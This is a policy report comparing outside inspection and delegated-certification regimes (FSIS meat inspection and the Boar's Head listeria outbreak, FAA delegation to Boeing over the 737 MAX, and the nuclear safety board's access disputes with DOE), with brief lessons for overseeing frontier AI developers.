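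Until July 2026, someone also had to cut open lymph nodes in each pig's jaw and feel its organs. FSIS decided that these steps were not needed for food safety and could spread bacteria between carcasses, according to The National Provisioner, a trade magazine.

Inspectors also check the plant itself. On their own authority, they can hold suspect meat, forbid the use of a dirty machine, or slow or stop the line. They give the plant a noncompliance record describing each breach of the rules, and later check that the plant has fixed the problem. More senior FSIS officials normally decide whether to suspend inspection on a production line or at the whole plant.

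Plants that only process meat must receive at least one inspection visit per shift. The inspector has similar powers there but may cover several plants in a day and is absent for most of production.

### Hazards that nobody can see

Inspectors are good at finding diseased animals by sight and smell, but they cannot detect salmonella that way. By the early 1990s, evidence was mounting that invisible bacteria were a greater danger to the public than visible defects, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). FSIS also thought that traditional inspection gave plants little reason to remove bad carcasses themselves, because a government inspector would do it for them.

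In 1996 FSIS required every plant to write and follow its own hazard-control plan, under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A plant that cooks ham, for instance, would identify surviving bacteria as a hazard and cooking as the step that controls it. It would set a minimum temperature, monitor the temperature during cooking, decide what to do with any ham that fell short, and keep records of each step. Inspectors check that the plan works and that the plant follows it. Bank supervisors had made a similar change a year earlier.

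FSIS inspectors also tested raw meat for salmonella as a check on these plans, but the Fifth Circuit held in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Dept. of Agriculture* (2001) that the agency could not require plants to meet its salmonella limits, because the bacteria alone did not make raw meat unsafe in the legal sense. A failed test was therefore not itself a violation. The agriculture secretary, Ann Veneman, replied that failed tests would still lead to an investigation and that the department could close plants that did not correct their faults, according to Progressive Grocer's *USDA to Keep Testing Meat Processors*.

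### "Inspecting people not carcasses"

FSIS wanted to go further and let plant employees do the sorting. In a pilot that began in 1999, employees at volunteer plants examined carcasses and removed bad ones. Federal inspectors watched them and examined random samples of the carcasses the employees had passed. A group of inspectors, their union and a consumer organization sued.

In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman* (2000, reproduced on FindLaw), the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) unanimously rejected the government's argument that an inspector who watches an employee examine a carcass has inspected it. "One might as well say that umpires are pitchers," Judge Randolph wrote, because they watch others throw baseballs. Federal inspectors under the pilot were "inspecting people not carcasses", but the law required them to make the critical decision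 about each carcass.

FSIS changed the pilot, and the dispute returned to the D.C. Circuit. Employees still sorted the carcasses first, but a federal inspector at the end of each poultry line now looked at every bird. Pig lines had inspectors at up to three fixed points, according to the court's opinion in *American Federation of Gov. Employees v. Veneman* (2002). AFGE, the inspectors' union, argued that this was too cursory to count as inspection. The court allowed the revised pilot because a federal inspector personally examined each carcass. It also warned that it might not uphold permanent rules, which the union stressed in *Court Okays Pilot Food Inspection Model for Now*.

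The two rulings kept a federal employee on every line but did not set a minimum time for inspecting each carcass. FSIS made the arrangement a permanent option for chicken and turkey plants in 2014 and for pig plants in 2019. Since then, the main dispute has been over line speed.

### A third of a second per chicken

In February 2026 FSIS proposed to raise the limits for plants that use the newer systems. The poultry figures below come from its *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026), and the pig figures from its *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)* (2026). The last column shows the time divided by the number of animals.

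| Animal | Federal inspectors on the line | Existing limit | Speeds allowed by waiver | Proposed limit | Time per animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | One, at the end | 140 a minute | Up to 175 | 175 a minute | 0.43 seconds now, 0.34 at 175 |
| Turkeys | One, at the end | 55 a minute | Up to 60, at one plant | 60 a minute | 1.1 seconds now, 1.0 at 60 |
| Pigs | Up to three | 1,106 an hour | 1,206 to 1,450 | None | 3.3 seconds now, 2.5 at 1,450 |

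Older poultry systems, in which inspectors do the sorting, have limits of 35 to 91 birds a minute. FSIS argues that an inspector can work faster under the newer systems because employees have already removed the bad birds and washed and trimmed the rest. That is reasonable, but nobody can examine a chicken closely in a third of a second, so the inspector is mostly checking that the sorting has not gone badly wrong. The court rejected a similar arrangement in 2000.

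FSIS abolished the pig limit in 2019, and the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), a union, sued. In 2021 a federal judge in Minnesota restored the limit because FSIS had asked for comments about workers' safety and then ignored them. FSIS later gave waivers to six plants, which slaughtered about 19% of the country's market hogs in 2024.

FSIS now says it has no authority over the safety of plant workers. Its inspectors may slow a line to protect the meat, but not to prevent injuries to workers. The agency also cites a study of the six plants, which found that faster lines raised the risk of muscle and joint injuries at only one. The number of pieces each worker handled per minute mattered more, and a plant can keep that number down by hiring more people. Mark Lauritsen of the UFCW told the farm-policy reporter Chris Clayton that the department's own studies had confirmed that faster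 lines increase the risk of harm.

Under the proposals, the inspector in charge could slow operations at any point if the plant lost control of its process or if inspectors could not examine each carcass properly. For pigs, this judgement would replace a fixed limit on line speed. A fixed limit is crude, but an inspector can enforce it with a stopwatch. Without a limit, the inspector has to convince the plant that its line is too fast while the plant is losing money.

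The existing limits apply until FSIS issues final rules. In May 2026 the agency was reviewing 76,243 comments on the two proposals, 4,437 of them unique (FSIS, 2026).

### Were the newer systems as safe?

FSIS has consistently reported good results, and in early 2002 it wrote that all the data from its 24 pilot plants showed improvement. GAO's *Food Safety* identified weaknesses in the pilot. The plants had volunteered, and FSIS compared each plant's results before and after the change, so a plant that was improving anyway would have made the new system look good.

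The evidence on pigs is also limited, but for different reasons. FSIS cites the completed pilot to show that plants can safely exceed the limit of 1,106 pigs an hour, but only five pig plants took part. Their average speed in 2013 was 1,099, just below the limit, although the fastest ran at 1,295.

Data from the six plants with waivers are more relevant. Between March 2022 and February 2025, inspectors found violations in 0.73% of general sanitation checks at these plants, compared with 5.86% at large traditional plants. The plants with waivers, which run faster, did slightly worse on some record-keeping rules. FSIS concludes that the six plants kept control of their process.

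The gap in sanitation is large, but it may have little to do with speed. FSIS also gives figures for May 2020 to June 2021, when the same plants had no speed limit either. It leaves out the months in between, which would have been the best test because the court's order held the same plants to 1,106 hogs an hour. A low rate of violations can also mean inspectors noticed less, although FSIS says the newer system frees them to do more checks away from the line.

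Tests for bacteria depend less on what inspectors notice. Salmonella turned up in 1.63% of samples at the six plants, almost the same as FSIS's 2010–11 national estimate of 1.66%. This is mildly reassuring, but the plants took their own samples, and the national figure was more than a decade old. FSIS had stopped its own routine salmonella testing of market hogs because it found so little. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) objects that the 2019 rule also dropped the salmonella standards for whole carcasses and let plants choose their own tests.

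For chickens, FSIS relies on a peer-reviewed study it commissioned, which used data from 2018 and 2019. The study found no significant increase in salmonella at plants with speed waivers compared with slower plants. Overall, faster lines have probably not made meat much more dangerous at the plants that have tried them. The effect at plants that have not sought a waiver is harder to predict.

### Sixty-nine records at Jarratt

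The Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, made liverwurst, ham and other meats that people eat without cooking. The main danger in such food is *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that grows even in a refrigerator and can persist for a long time in damp parts of a factory. In 2024, contaminated liverwurst from the plant sickened 61 people in 19 states, ten of whom died.

State employees inspected the Boar's Head plant on FSIS's behalf, under an agreement with Virginia. They had the same training as federal inspectors and entered their findings in the same database. Audacy's *'Inadequate sanitation practices' at Boar's Head contributed to deadly listeria outbreak* reports 69 noncompliance records, which mentioned insects and black and green mould. One inspector described blood puddled on the floor and "a rancid smell in the cooler", according to ABC News' *Boar's Head plant linked to deadly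 outbreak broke food safety rules*. Officials said Boar's Head had taken corrective action when inspectors found problems.

FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) lists other warning signs. Inspectors had found meat and fat from the previous day on equipment, water dripping onto exposed food, and cracked floors that could hold moisture. These conditions mattered especially at Jarratt because the plant relied on cleaning alone to control listeria. Other plants also treat the finished product or add something that slows the bacteria's growth.

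The government's laboratory tests also missed the problem. FSIS tested a sample of Jarratt's products every month, the most its routine programme allowed. After the outbreak began, investigators took 81 samples in two days, and only one was positive. It came from a pallet jack, a trolley that moved between the raw and ready-to-eat areas.

The decisive evidence came from outside the plant. On July 25, Maryland's health department confirmed listeria in an unopened package of liverwurst from a shop, and FSIS suspended inspection on the line that produced it the same day. Four days later, genetic tests matched the package to the outbreak, the pallet jack result came back, and FSIS stopped production at the whole plant. Boar's Head recalled more than seven million pounds of meat and closed the plant indefinitely in September.

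FSIS could therefore act quickly once it had proof of contamination, but it had no comparable response to dozens of separate signs that contamination was likely. The review found that the records showed a pattern of elevated risk, and that inspectors needed better training and tools to recognize such patterns. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had also seen warning signs without understanding what they meant together.

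Noncompliance records are routine, which is part of the difficulty. At the large traditional pig plants, inspectors found a violation in about one sanitation check in 17, so one more record is unlikely to cause alarm. Each record is also closed once the plant fixes the particular fault, which makes it easy to treat the tenth dirty machine like the first. Every month, however, an FSIS program listed plants with high rates of violations related to public health so that district offices could consider a deeper review. The agency did not mention in its account of the outbreak whether Jarratt was ever on the list.

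Judging inspection at about 2,600 ready-to-eat plants by its worst recent failure would be unfair. FSIS reports large declines in listeria over two decades, and outbreaks that inspectors prevent leave little evidence. The Jarratt plant also had the weaker form of continuous inspection used in processing. But more inspection hours there would mainly have produced more records, and FSIS already had plenty of them.

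FSIS now has inspectors check every ready-to-eat plant weekly for specific listeria risks, such as leaks, broken floors and positive results from the company's own tests. District offices review the results for signs of a wider problem, and supervisors must visit in person when an in-depth review finds one. These changes address the right weakness because they make someone other than the daily inspector assess the plant as a whole. But that person still has to judge whether to act, and no set number of repeated violations automatically stops production.

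Aleccia (2025) reported in *USDA inspectors found insects, slime and ‘general filth’ at Boar’s Head plants* that inspectors had recorded unsanitary conditions at three other Boar's Head plants. Edwards (2025) reported in *Boar's Head Plant to Reopen After Deadly Listeria Outbreak, but Concerns Remain* that recent inspections were still finding similar problems at other company sites when federal officials said in August 2025 that Jarratt would reopen.

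## Aircraft safety checks delegated to company employees

Aviation law allows an aircraft maker's own employees to carry out inspections and sign the certificate while Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) staff oversee them. The D.C. Circuit rejected a roughly similar arrangement for slaughterhouses in 2000.

### Who works for whom

49 USC 44702(d) lets the FAA delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate, as well as the issuing of the certificate. The FAA can withdraw a delegation at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate.

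The detailed rules, in 14 CFR part 183, provide for two kinds of designee. The first is an individual, such as an engineer who approves repairs or a doctor who examines pilots. The second is a unit of two or more people inside a company that holds an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA (2005) created ODAs by regulation and introduced them in 2009, partly to ease its workload. The FAA deals directly with individual designees, but with an ODA it approves the company's procedures manual and the company runs the unit.

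| | Individual designee | Member of a company unit |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the person | The FAA | The company; at firms that design aircraft, the FAA must approve new members |
| Who pays | The person's employer or clients | The company or one of its suppliers |
| Who supervises the work | The FAA | The company, under the FAA's general supervision |
| Who can end the appointment | The FAA | The company or the FAA |

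The eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* requires the company to give unit members enough authority to do the job and to keep their other duties from interfering with it. The FAA may inspect the company's facilities and records at any time. But unit members still depend for their salary and promotions on the company whose work they are judging.

The FAA still issues the type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, and it can reserve any individual finding for its own engineers. A unit member may not issue an approval until the FAA has made the findings it reserved.

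At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's unit had roughly 1,500 members. According to World of Aviation, the FAA office that oversaw it had 47 employees, or one for about every 32 members. The FAA's announcements about Boeing in 2025 and 2026 include no newer figure for either.

### A seat, from drawing to approval

Suppose Boeing wants to fit a new passenger seat. FAA rules require the seat to protect its occupant in a crash test that reaches at least 16 times the force of gravity. Boeing writes a plan that lists the rule and proposes a test. The FAA reviews the plan and decides whether to judge the result itself. For a seat, it would normally leave that judgment to Boeing's unit, because the test is routine and has a clear pass mark.

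Engineers then draw the seat and write test instructions, which a unit member approves. Another unit member checks that the test seat matches the drawings. Someone from the unit watches the test. Finally, a unit member reads the engineers' report, decides whether the seat meets the rule and signs a form on the FAA's behalf.

That signature counts as the FAA's own finding. The agency relies on it and many others when it approves the aircraft's design. It can ask for the file and repeat the analysis, but usually does neither.

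Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery. As Airways points out, the certificate covers one aircraft and does not reopen the approval of the design. Boeing's unit has at times handled both design approval and aircraft certification, and the two jobs have gone wrong in different ways.

### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS was originally for rare manoeuvres at high speed, but in 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. It relied on a single sensor, so faulty readings from that sensor could set it off repeatedly.

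That happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

The FAA at first kept the review of the safety assessment covering MCAS for itself, but later delegated the review to Boeing's unit. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a false activation within a few seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds, and Boeing classed the result as catastrophic. Several unit members knew about the test, but none told the FAA.

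A letter from leaders of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a plan at Boeing to present MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system. A new system might have attracted closer scrutiny and required more pilot training. One person involved in the plan was authorized to act for the FAA.

The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though both had followed the established certification process. This is perhaps the most troubling finding about the MAX, because it means the FAA could lose track of a dangerous system without anyone breaking the rules on delegation.

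Investigators also looked at pressure on the unit's members. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. DOT OIG found that the unit's structure did not make its members independent enough. The same engineer could work on a design and then approve it for the FAA.

Boeing later settled two FAA cases for $1.21 million, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Both alleged undue pressure on unit members or interference with their work, and one concerned the inspection of a finished aircraft.

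The House report, written by Democratic staff, blamed both Boeing's mistakes and "regulatory capture" at the FAA. Having government employees do the checks does not necessarily prevent capture. Before letting the MAX fly again, the FAA tested how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, and a Senate Commerce Committee investigation concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced those tests.

### How the prosecution ended

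The criminal case concerned how much training MAX pilots would need, a decision the FAA had kept for itself. Prosecutors alleged that two Boeing technical pilots had misled the responsible FAA group about the changes to MCAS. The group left MCAS out of its report on training, and airlines' pilot manuals did not explain the system.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and, on the same day, filed an agreement to defer the prosecution. In the agreement, Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other.

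The agreement was due to expire on January 7, 2024. Two days earlier, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, as a lawyer for the victims' families recounts in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). That May, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024.

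In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed to drop the case in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal also let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant. Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge in November after concluding that he had no authority to refuse. He nevertheless wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to Insurance Journal (2026).

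The families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit held that the Justice Department had not violated their rights and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal itself (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The court refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). More than seven years after the second crash, no court had convicted Boeing or anyone who worked there of deceiving the FAA. The payments were large, but an individual engineer or manager would have little reason to fear prison.

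### The 2020 reforms

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Some of its changes respond directly to MCAS. Makers of large aircraft must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change an aircraft's flight path on their own. This duty to volunteer information is somewhat like the one nuclear plants have. Before the FAA delegates the approval of a critical system, it must also check the company's assumptions about how pilots will behave, unless the task is routine.

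Companies could previously appoint members of their units under their own FAA-approved procedures. Under 49 USC 44741, a firm that designs aircraft or their major parts now proposes new members, and the FAA has 30 days to approve or reject each one. The FAA can withdraw its approval later, and the person cannot challenge that decision in court. The law also ordered a review of everyone already serving in the units of large-aircraft makers.

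The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* makes it illegal for a supervisor at a large-aircraft maker to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, punishable by a civil fine. It defines interference as "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats, or as giving the person conflicting duties. Mentioning every morning that an airline is waiting for its aircraft would probably not meet this definition, although most pressure at work is of that kind.

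Unit members must report interference to an office in their own company. That office investigates and sends the results to the FAA. Boeing is therefore the first to judge whether it has put pressure on a unit member.

The FAA and Boeing have been slow to handle allegations of undue pressure. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) reviewed 34 such allegations that Boeing had reported. The FAA had closed only 14, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days. Boeing used to take almost six months to notify the FAA of an allegation. It cut this to seven days or less in 2023, but still left out details that the FAA needed to judge Boeing's investigations.

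An employee who waits a year for an answer may well decide not to complain again. The delays also affected bigger decisions. In August 2023, FAA managers asked to give Boeing back its authority to certify finished aircraft. They did not know that their colleagues were still investigating these allegations.

### The missing bolts

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, after quality problems, for the 787 in 2022. FAA inspectors issued them instead. The official who drafted the 2023 request to return this authority to Boeing thought that the quality of its aircraft was improving steadily. But when the Transportation Department's inspector general analysed the same official's figures for the 737, it found that the average number of problems per inspection had risen by 0.091 a month since December 2020, or nearly three more per aircraft by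 July 2023. The FAA said it had criteria for returning the authority but could not produce them when the auditors asked.

The request was still awaiting approval on January 5, 2024, when a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 that was only about two months old. Nobody died. Mechanics at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug to repair damaged rivets and closed it without the bolts that held it in place.

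Only FAA employees could issue certificates for the MAX at the time, so Boeing's unit was not to blame for the final check. An FAA employee must have passed the aircraft with the door plug's bolts missing. The cabin lining covered the plug by then, so even a careful inspector would probably not have noticed. To catch the fault, an inspector would have had to be there when the mechanics closed the plug, or to find that nobody had recorded the work properly.

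The FAA audited Boeing and its suppliers more than 300 times in three years, although its policy required only 54 audits. But final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, and inspectors largely chose what to audit based on their own experience and what was happening that day. They rarely visited outside the weekday first shift, so they never saw some tasks that Boeing did at other times. The FAA's database recorded which processes they had checked only when they found a fault. The 2024 audit recommended better planning and better software.

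### More inspectors, and a return to self-certification

After the accident, the FAA put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and in those of Spirit AeroSystems, which made the MAX's fuselage. Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on paperwork. It planned to increase the number of inspectors at the two companies from about two dozen to 55. The extra inspectors watched critical stages of production and talked to workers. This brought the FAA closer to the nuclear model, though the agency did so by choice.

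The FAA then returned the final check to Boeing in stages. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to spend more time on earlier stages of production. In July 2026, the agency reported that its findings and Boeing's had been comparable over eight months, and from July 20 it let Boeing issue all certificates for both models (FAA, 2026).

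Alternating weeks made this a fairly good test, because the same factories built the aircraft in both sets of weeks. But Boeing's unit knew that the FAA was comparing results, which gave its members a strong reason to be strict. The two sides' findings would also match if neither could see a fault, as with the missing bolts. The test is better evidence that Boeing's inspectors can do this job than that they will keep doing it well under pressure to deliver.

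That pressure could grow as production rises. The FAA has raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). By November 2026, Boeing was still struggling to increase production from 42 a month to 47, and said it would not rush.

The inspector general announced a new audit that month of the FAA's oversight of manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). Suppliers are a known weakness. The 2024 audit found that only one of seven 787 fuselage sections had a complete record of the first inspection, which is meant to prove that the factory can make the section correctly. That section was also the only one with no reported manufacturing errors.

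### Expertise and loyalty

Supporters of delegation can point out that the people who best understand a new wing usually work for the company designing it. The FAA would struggle to hire enough of them, and those it hired would gradually fall behind. Even if it could hire enough, thousands of routine findings would take up their time. A company unit can also approve a test on the day it is ready, while an FAA engineer might have other projects to review first.

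The speed is hard to measure. The FAA approved the smallest MAX, the MAX-7, in August 2026 after almost a decade of review. The agency did or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls and pilots' behaviour, but Boeing also had to redesign the engine's anti-ice system, so the FAA's closer involvement explains only part of the delay.

The obvious objection to delegation is divided loyalty. Even honest unit members may hesitate to stop a project that their colleagues have worked on for years. The FAA's loss of skill may matter as much. Its engineers learn to judge safety assessments partly through practice, and if they mostly check that Boeing followed its manual, they may not recognize a bad assumption. The 2021 audit found that engineers in the Boeing office had trouble balancing certification work with oversight.

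On the evidence from Boeing, delegation seems reasonably safe for routine checks with a clear pass mark, such as the seat test, and much riskier for new systems whose dangers the regulator does not yet understand. The FAA now seems to divide the work roughly this way. It reviewed the MAX-7's most critical systems itself and returned the final check on finished aircraft to Boeing. A frontier AI developer would have few tests with an agreed pass mark, so a unit of its own employees, or the licensed private verifiers that some proposals favour, would mostly face questions like the ones Boeing and the FAA got wrong with MCAS.

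## Resident inspectors who advise but cannot order at nuclear weapons sites

The outside inspectors at US nuclear weapons sites work for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, or the Board), a small federal agency with a right to see almost anything that bears on nuclear safety at the sites. Unlike the FAA, which can ground an aircraft, and the NRC, which can shut a reactor, the Board has no power to license, fine or stop anyone.

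Congress created the Board in 1988. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), the government had shielded weapons production from outside oversight during the Cold War, and plant workers and nearby communities suffered serious harm. Congress still left the Department of Energy (DOE) in charge of safety. Under 42 USC 2286a (reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §2286a*), the Board advises the Secretary of Energy "as operator and regulator" of the sites. DOE owns the plants, hires the companies that run them and writes the safety rules they follow.

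By law the Board has five members, all experts in nuclear safety, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three may belong to the same political party, according to Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 2286*. The Board has about 130 employees, according to SRS Watch, a campaign group.

### Getting past the gate without a licence

The companies that run weapons sites hold no licence that a regulator could take away, so the Board's right of entry comes from a duty on DOE, which owns the sites. Because DOE is their customer, the companies have to let the Board in too. Under 42 USC 2286c, the Secretary of Energy must provide "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information "the Board considers necessary". Another provision, in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2286b*, lets the Board station staff at any of DOE's defence nuclear facilities.

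To protect secrets, the law lets the Secretary refuse access to an individual who lacks the right security clearance or does not need the access for their work. The Board may see any weapons information it needs for its job, although it does not oversee the safety of the weapons themselves. Without that information, it could hardly judge the work at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons.

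On paper, the Board's right of access is at least as broad as the NRC's. It is harder to enforce because DOE, the department being inspected, is also the one that must grant access. If DOE refuses, the access law provides only for the Board to tell Congress in a report every six months.

The Board can review DOE's safety standards, examine how the sites design and run their facilities, and require DOE to report to it by a set date. It can also investigate particular events. In October 2025, for example, it sent DOE the results of an investigation into how Pantex checks the quality of parts that keep nuclear explosives safe during handling. Workers had complained about the checks, and the Board identified 19 possible improvements.

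The Board's strongest tool is a formal recommendation. Before issuing one, the Board must consider the risk and whether the remedy is technically and economically feasible. The Secretary must reply publicly but may reject it.

### One page a week

The Board has resident inspectors at five major weapons sites, according to Defense Daily. These are Pantex, Hanford in Washington state, Los Alamos in New Mexico, Savannah River in South Carolina and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The inspectors write a one-page report each week on their site's events, accomplishments and concerns, according to DNFSB's website. They wrote 249 in fiscal year 2025, or nearly one per site per week, Weapons Complex Monitor's count shows. For some other sites, including the Nevada test site and the Livermore and Sandia laboratories, DNFSB's *Reports* lists monthly reports instead.

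A resident who sees a crew doing something dangerous can speak up but cannot order the crew to stop. DOE told its field offices in March 2026 that they may disregard any instruction to stop from a resident.

Anyone could read the weekly reports online until July 2026, when the Board stopped posting them while it worked with DOE on a "document sensitivity review process", according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. Some staff reports were reaching the press again by the autumn. ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026) drew on a September staff report about the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a burial site for nuclear waste in New Mexico. An agency that relies on publicity is weakened if the department it watches can delay its reports. The same would be true of an AI evaluator who needed the company's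 consent to publish.

### The tritium recommendation

Savannah River processes tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The Board was concerned that a severe accident there, such as an earthquake that started a fire, could expose people working nearby to large doses of tritium. In 2019 the Board issued a formal recommendation on the safety of the tritium facilities, and DOE rejected it.

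The Board could not appeal, so it used its power to demand reports. In October 2023 it told DOE to report every year on its upgrades to safety systems and its further analysis of the danger. DOE missed the report due on April 4, 2026, and the Board told Congress that it was still waiting for it in July (DNFSB, 2026).

DOE seems to have accepted part of the Board's concern, since it had upgrades to report. The Board's persistence may have helped, but seven years after the recommendation, nobody outside DOE can tell how much of the danger remains.

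In an earlier case at the same site, the Board recommended in 2012 decontaminating a building where a fire could have exposed more than 1,000 workers to thousands of times the recommended annual limit of radiation. Six years later, DOE had still not resolved the problem to the Board's satisfaction, according to ProPublica's *Nuclear Safety Board Slams Energy Department Plan to Weaken Oversight* (2018).

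### Order 140.1

A 2001 manual, written with the Board's input, set out how DOE staff and contractors should deal with the Board. In May 2018, DOE replaced it with Order 140.1, which narrowed the Board's access in several ways.

DOE sorts nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could spread. The order exempted those in Hazard Category 3 and below, where the worst effects would stay close to the accident. It also exempted facilities and activities that could not harm "public health and safety", and it defined the public as people outside the site boundary, which left out the workers. The order let DOE withhold drafts and other documents produced in its internal deliberations.

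The Board's staff calculated that the order could limit its oversight to 29% of DOE's defence nuclear facilities and end its role at WIPP (DNFSB, 2018). At a public hearing that August, the Board's technical director warned that it could also lose access to contractors' hazard analyses for each facility. In April 2019, Board member Joyce Connery said that DOE had twice in a row shut Board staff out of meetings at one site (Leone, 2019, *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order*).

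DOE had an arguable case for some of these restrictions. Officials may discuss a draft more frankly if outsiders won't read it, and a small agency might do better to concentrate on the most dangerous buildings. But the Board objected on legal grounds to DOE making that decision. The law promised the Board access to what it considered necessary, so DOE could not draw up its own exemptions, however sensible. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) largely supported the Board, finding that the order restricted its access to information in ways that the law in force in 2018 did not.

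By then Congress had limited the grounds on which the Secretary could refuse the Board access, in the defence authorization act for 2020. The act also added the health and safety of employees and contractors to the Board's mission and confirmed that the Board could see deliberative documents. In return, the Board may not publish them.

DOE issued a revised order in June 2020, but Nuclear News' *GAO* (2020) reported that some of the concerns remained. GAO called for a written agreement, and in 2021 Congress told DOE and the Board to make one. They signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022 and a supplement that June. These covered everyday matters such as access to meetings, schedules and site databases, and how DOE would consult the Board about changes to its safety rules.

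The settlement held for a while. DNFSB (2025) told Congress in July that DOE had not denied the board any information in the previous six months.

### Eight refusals in six months

The dispute returned within months. On March 10, 2026, two senior DOE officials, James McConnell and Greg Sosson, sent field offices new instructions on dealing with the Board. They wrote that the Board was an advisory body, that it could review only standards "currently applicable" at the sites, and that DOE would not give it drafts. Staff who doubted whether a request was within the Board's authority were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters.

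The Board attached the memo to a letter of protest in April (DNFSB, 2026). It has much the better argument on drafts, since forbidding it to publish deliberative documents would be pointless if it could never receive them. The memo also cited the rule that weapons safety is outside the Board's functions, but left out the next sentence, which gives the Board access to weapons information. McConnell and Sosson had a better point about non-nuclear or non-defence facilities, which the Board does not oversee. Even there, if DOE redacts a report before the Board sees it, the Board has to trust DOE's judgement of what is relevant.

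The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, had begun withdrawing access even before the memo. The Board's July report to Congress listed eight explicit refusals in the first half of 2026, including these:

| What NNSA refused | Why the Board wanted it | NNSA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A regular safety call with all its sites | To hear about safety problems and lessons learned | The call was for NNSA and its contractors |
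| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge | To follow activities at the plant | They contained deliberative information |
| Planning meetings on buildings and equipment | To see which safety upgrades came first | The plans were not final and largely concerned other facilities |
| Technical reviews behind two safety exemptions at Pantex | To check whether the exemptions were justified | The reviews were for internal use |
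| Meetings about nuclear experiments in Nevada | To plan its oversight of hazardous work | None beyond an "internal review" |

Board staff had attended the planning meetings since NNSA began them a decade earlier. Other requests went unanswered. The Board called its access problems the most significant in its history.

Some refusals stopped safety work. Board staff had been examining the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives at Pantex, because a faulty tester could send current into a weapon. NNSA took part in two meetings about the testers, then paused its help on March 11 while it considered whether the subject was within the Board's jurisdiction. By July NNSA had not announced a decision, and the Board told Congress that it had been unable to conduct the review.

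DOE was also rewriting its safety rules and had withheld many of the drafts from the Board. In August it announced "Project Velocity", which revised 46 directives for its laboratories, production plants and other sites, and cancelled four. DOE described this as a shift from checking procedures to holding contractors responsible for results. That may be a reasonable aim, but part of the Board's job is to assess whether such changes are safe, and its advice is most useful before they take effect.

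### One member out of five

The Board needs three members for a quorum. It lost its quorum in October 2023, regained it the next year, and lost it again when Connery retired in January 2025. The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left that October when his second term ended. Patricia Lee is now the only member, and her term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The 2020 act that strengthened the Board's access also stopped most members from staying on after their terms expire, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025).

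In early 2026, after a year without a quorum, the Board lost its power to issue formal recommendations, according to The Spokesman-Review. The Secretary was always free to reject a recommendation but had to answer it in public. Informal advice is easier to ignore.

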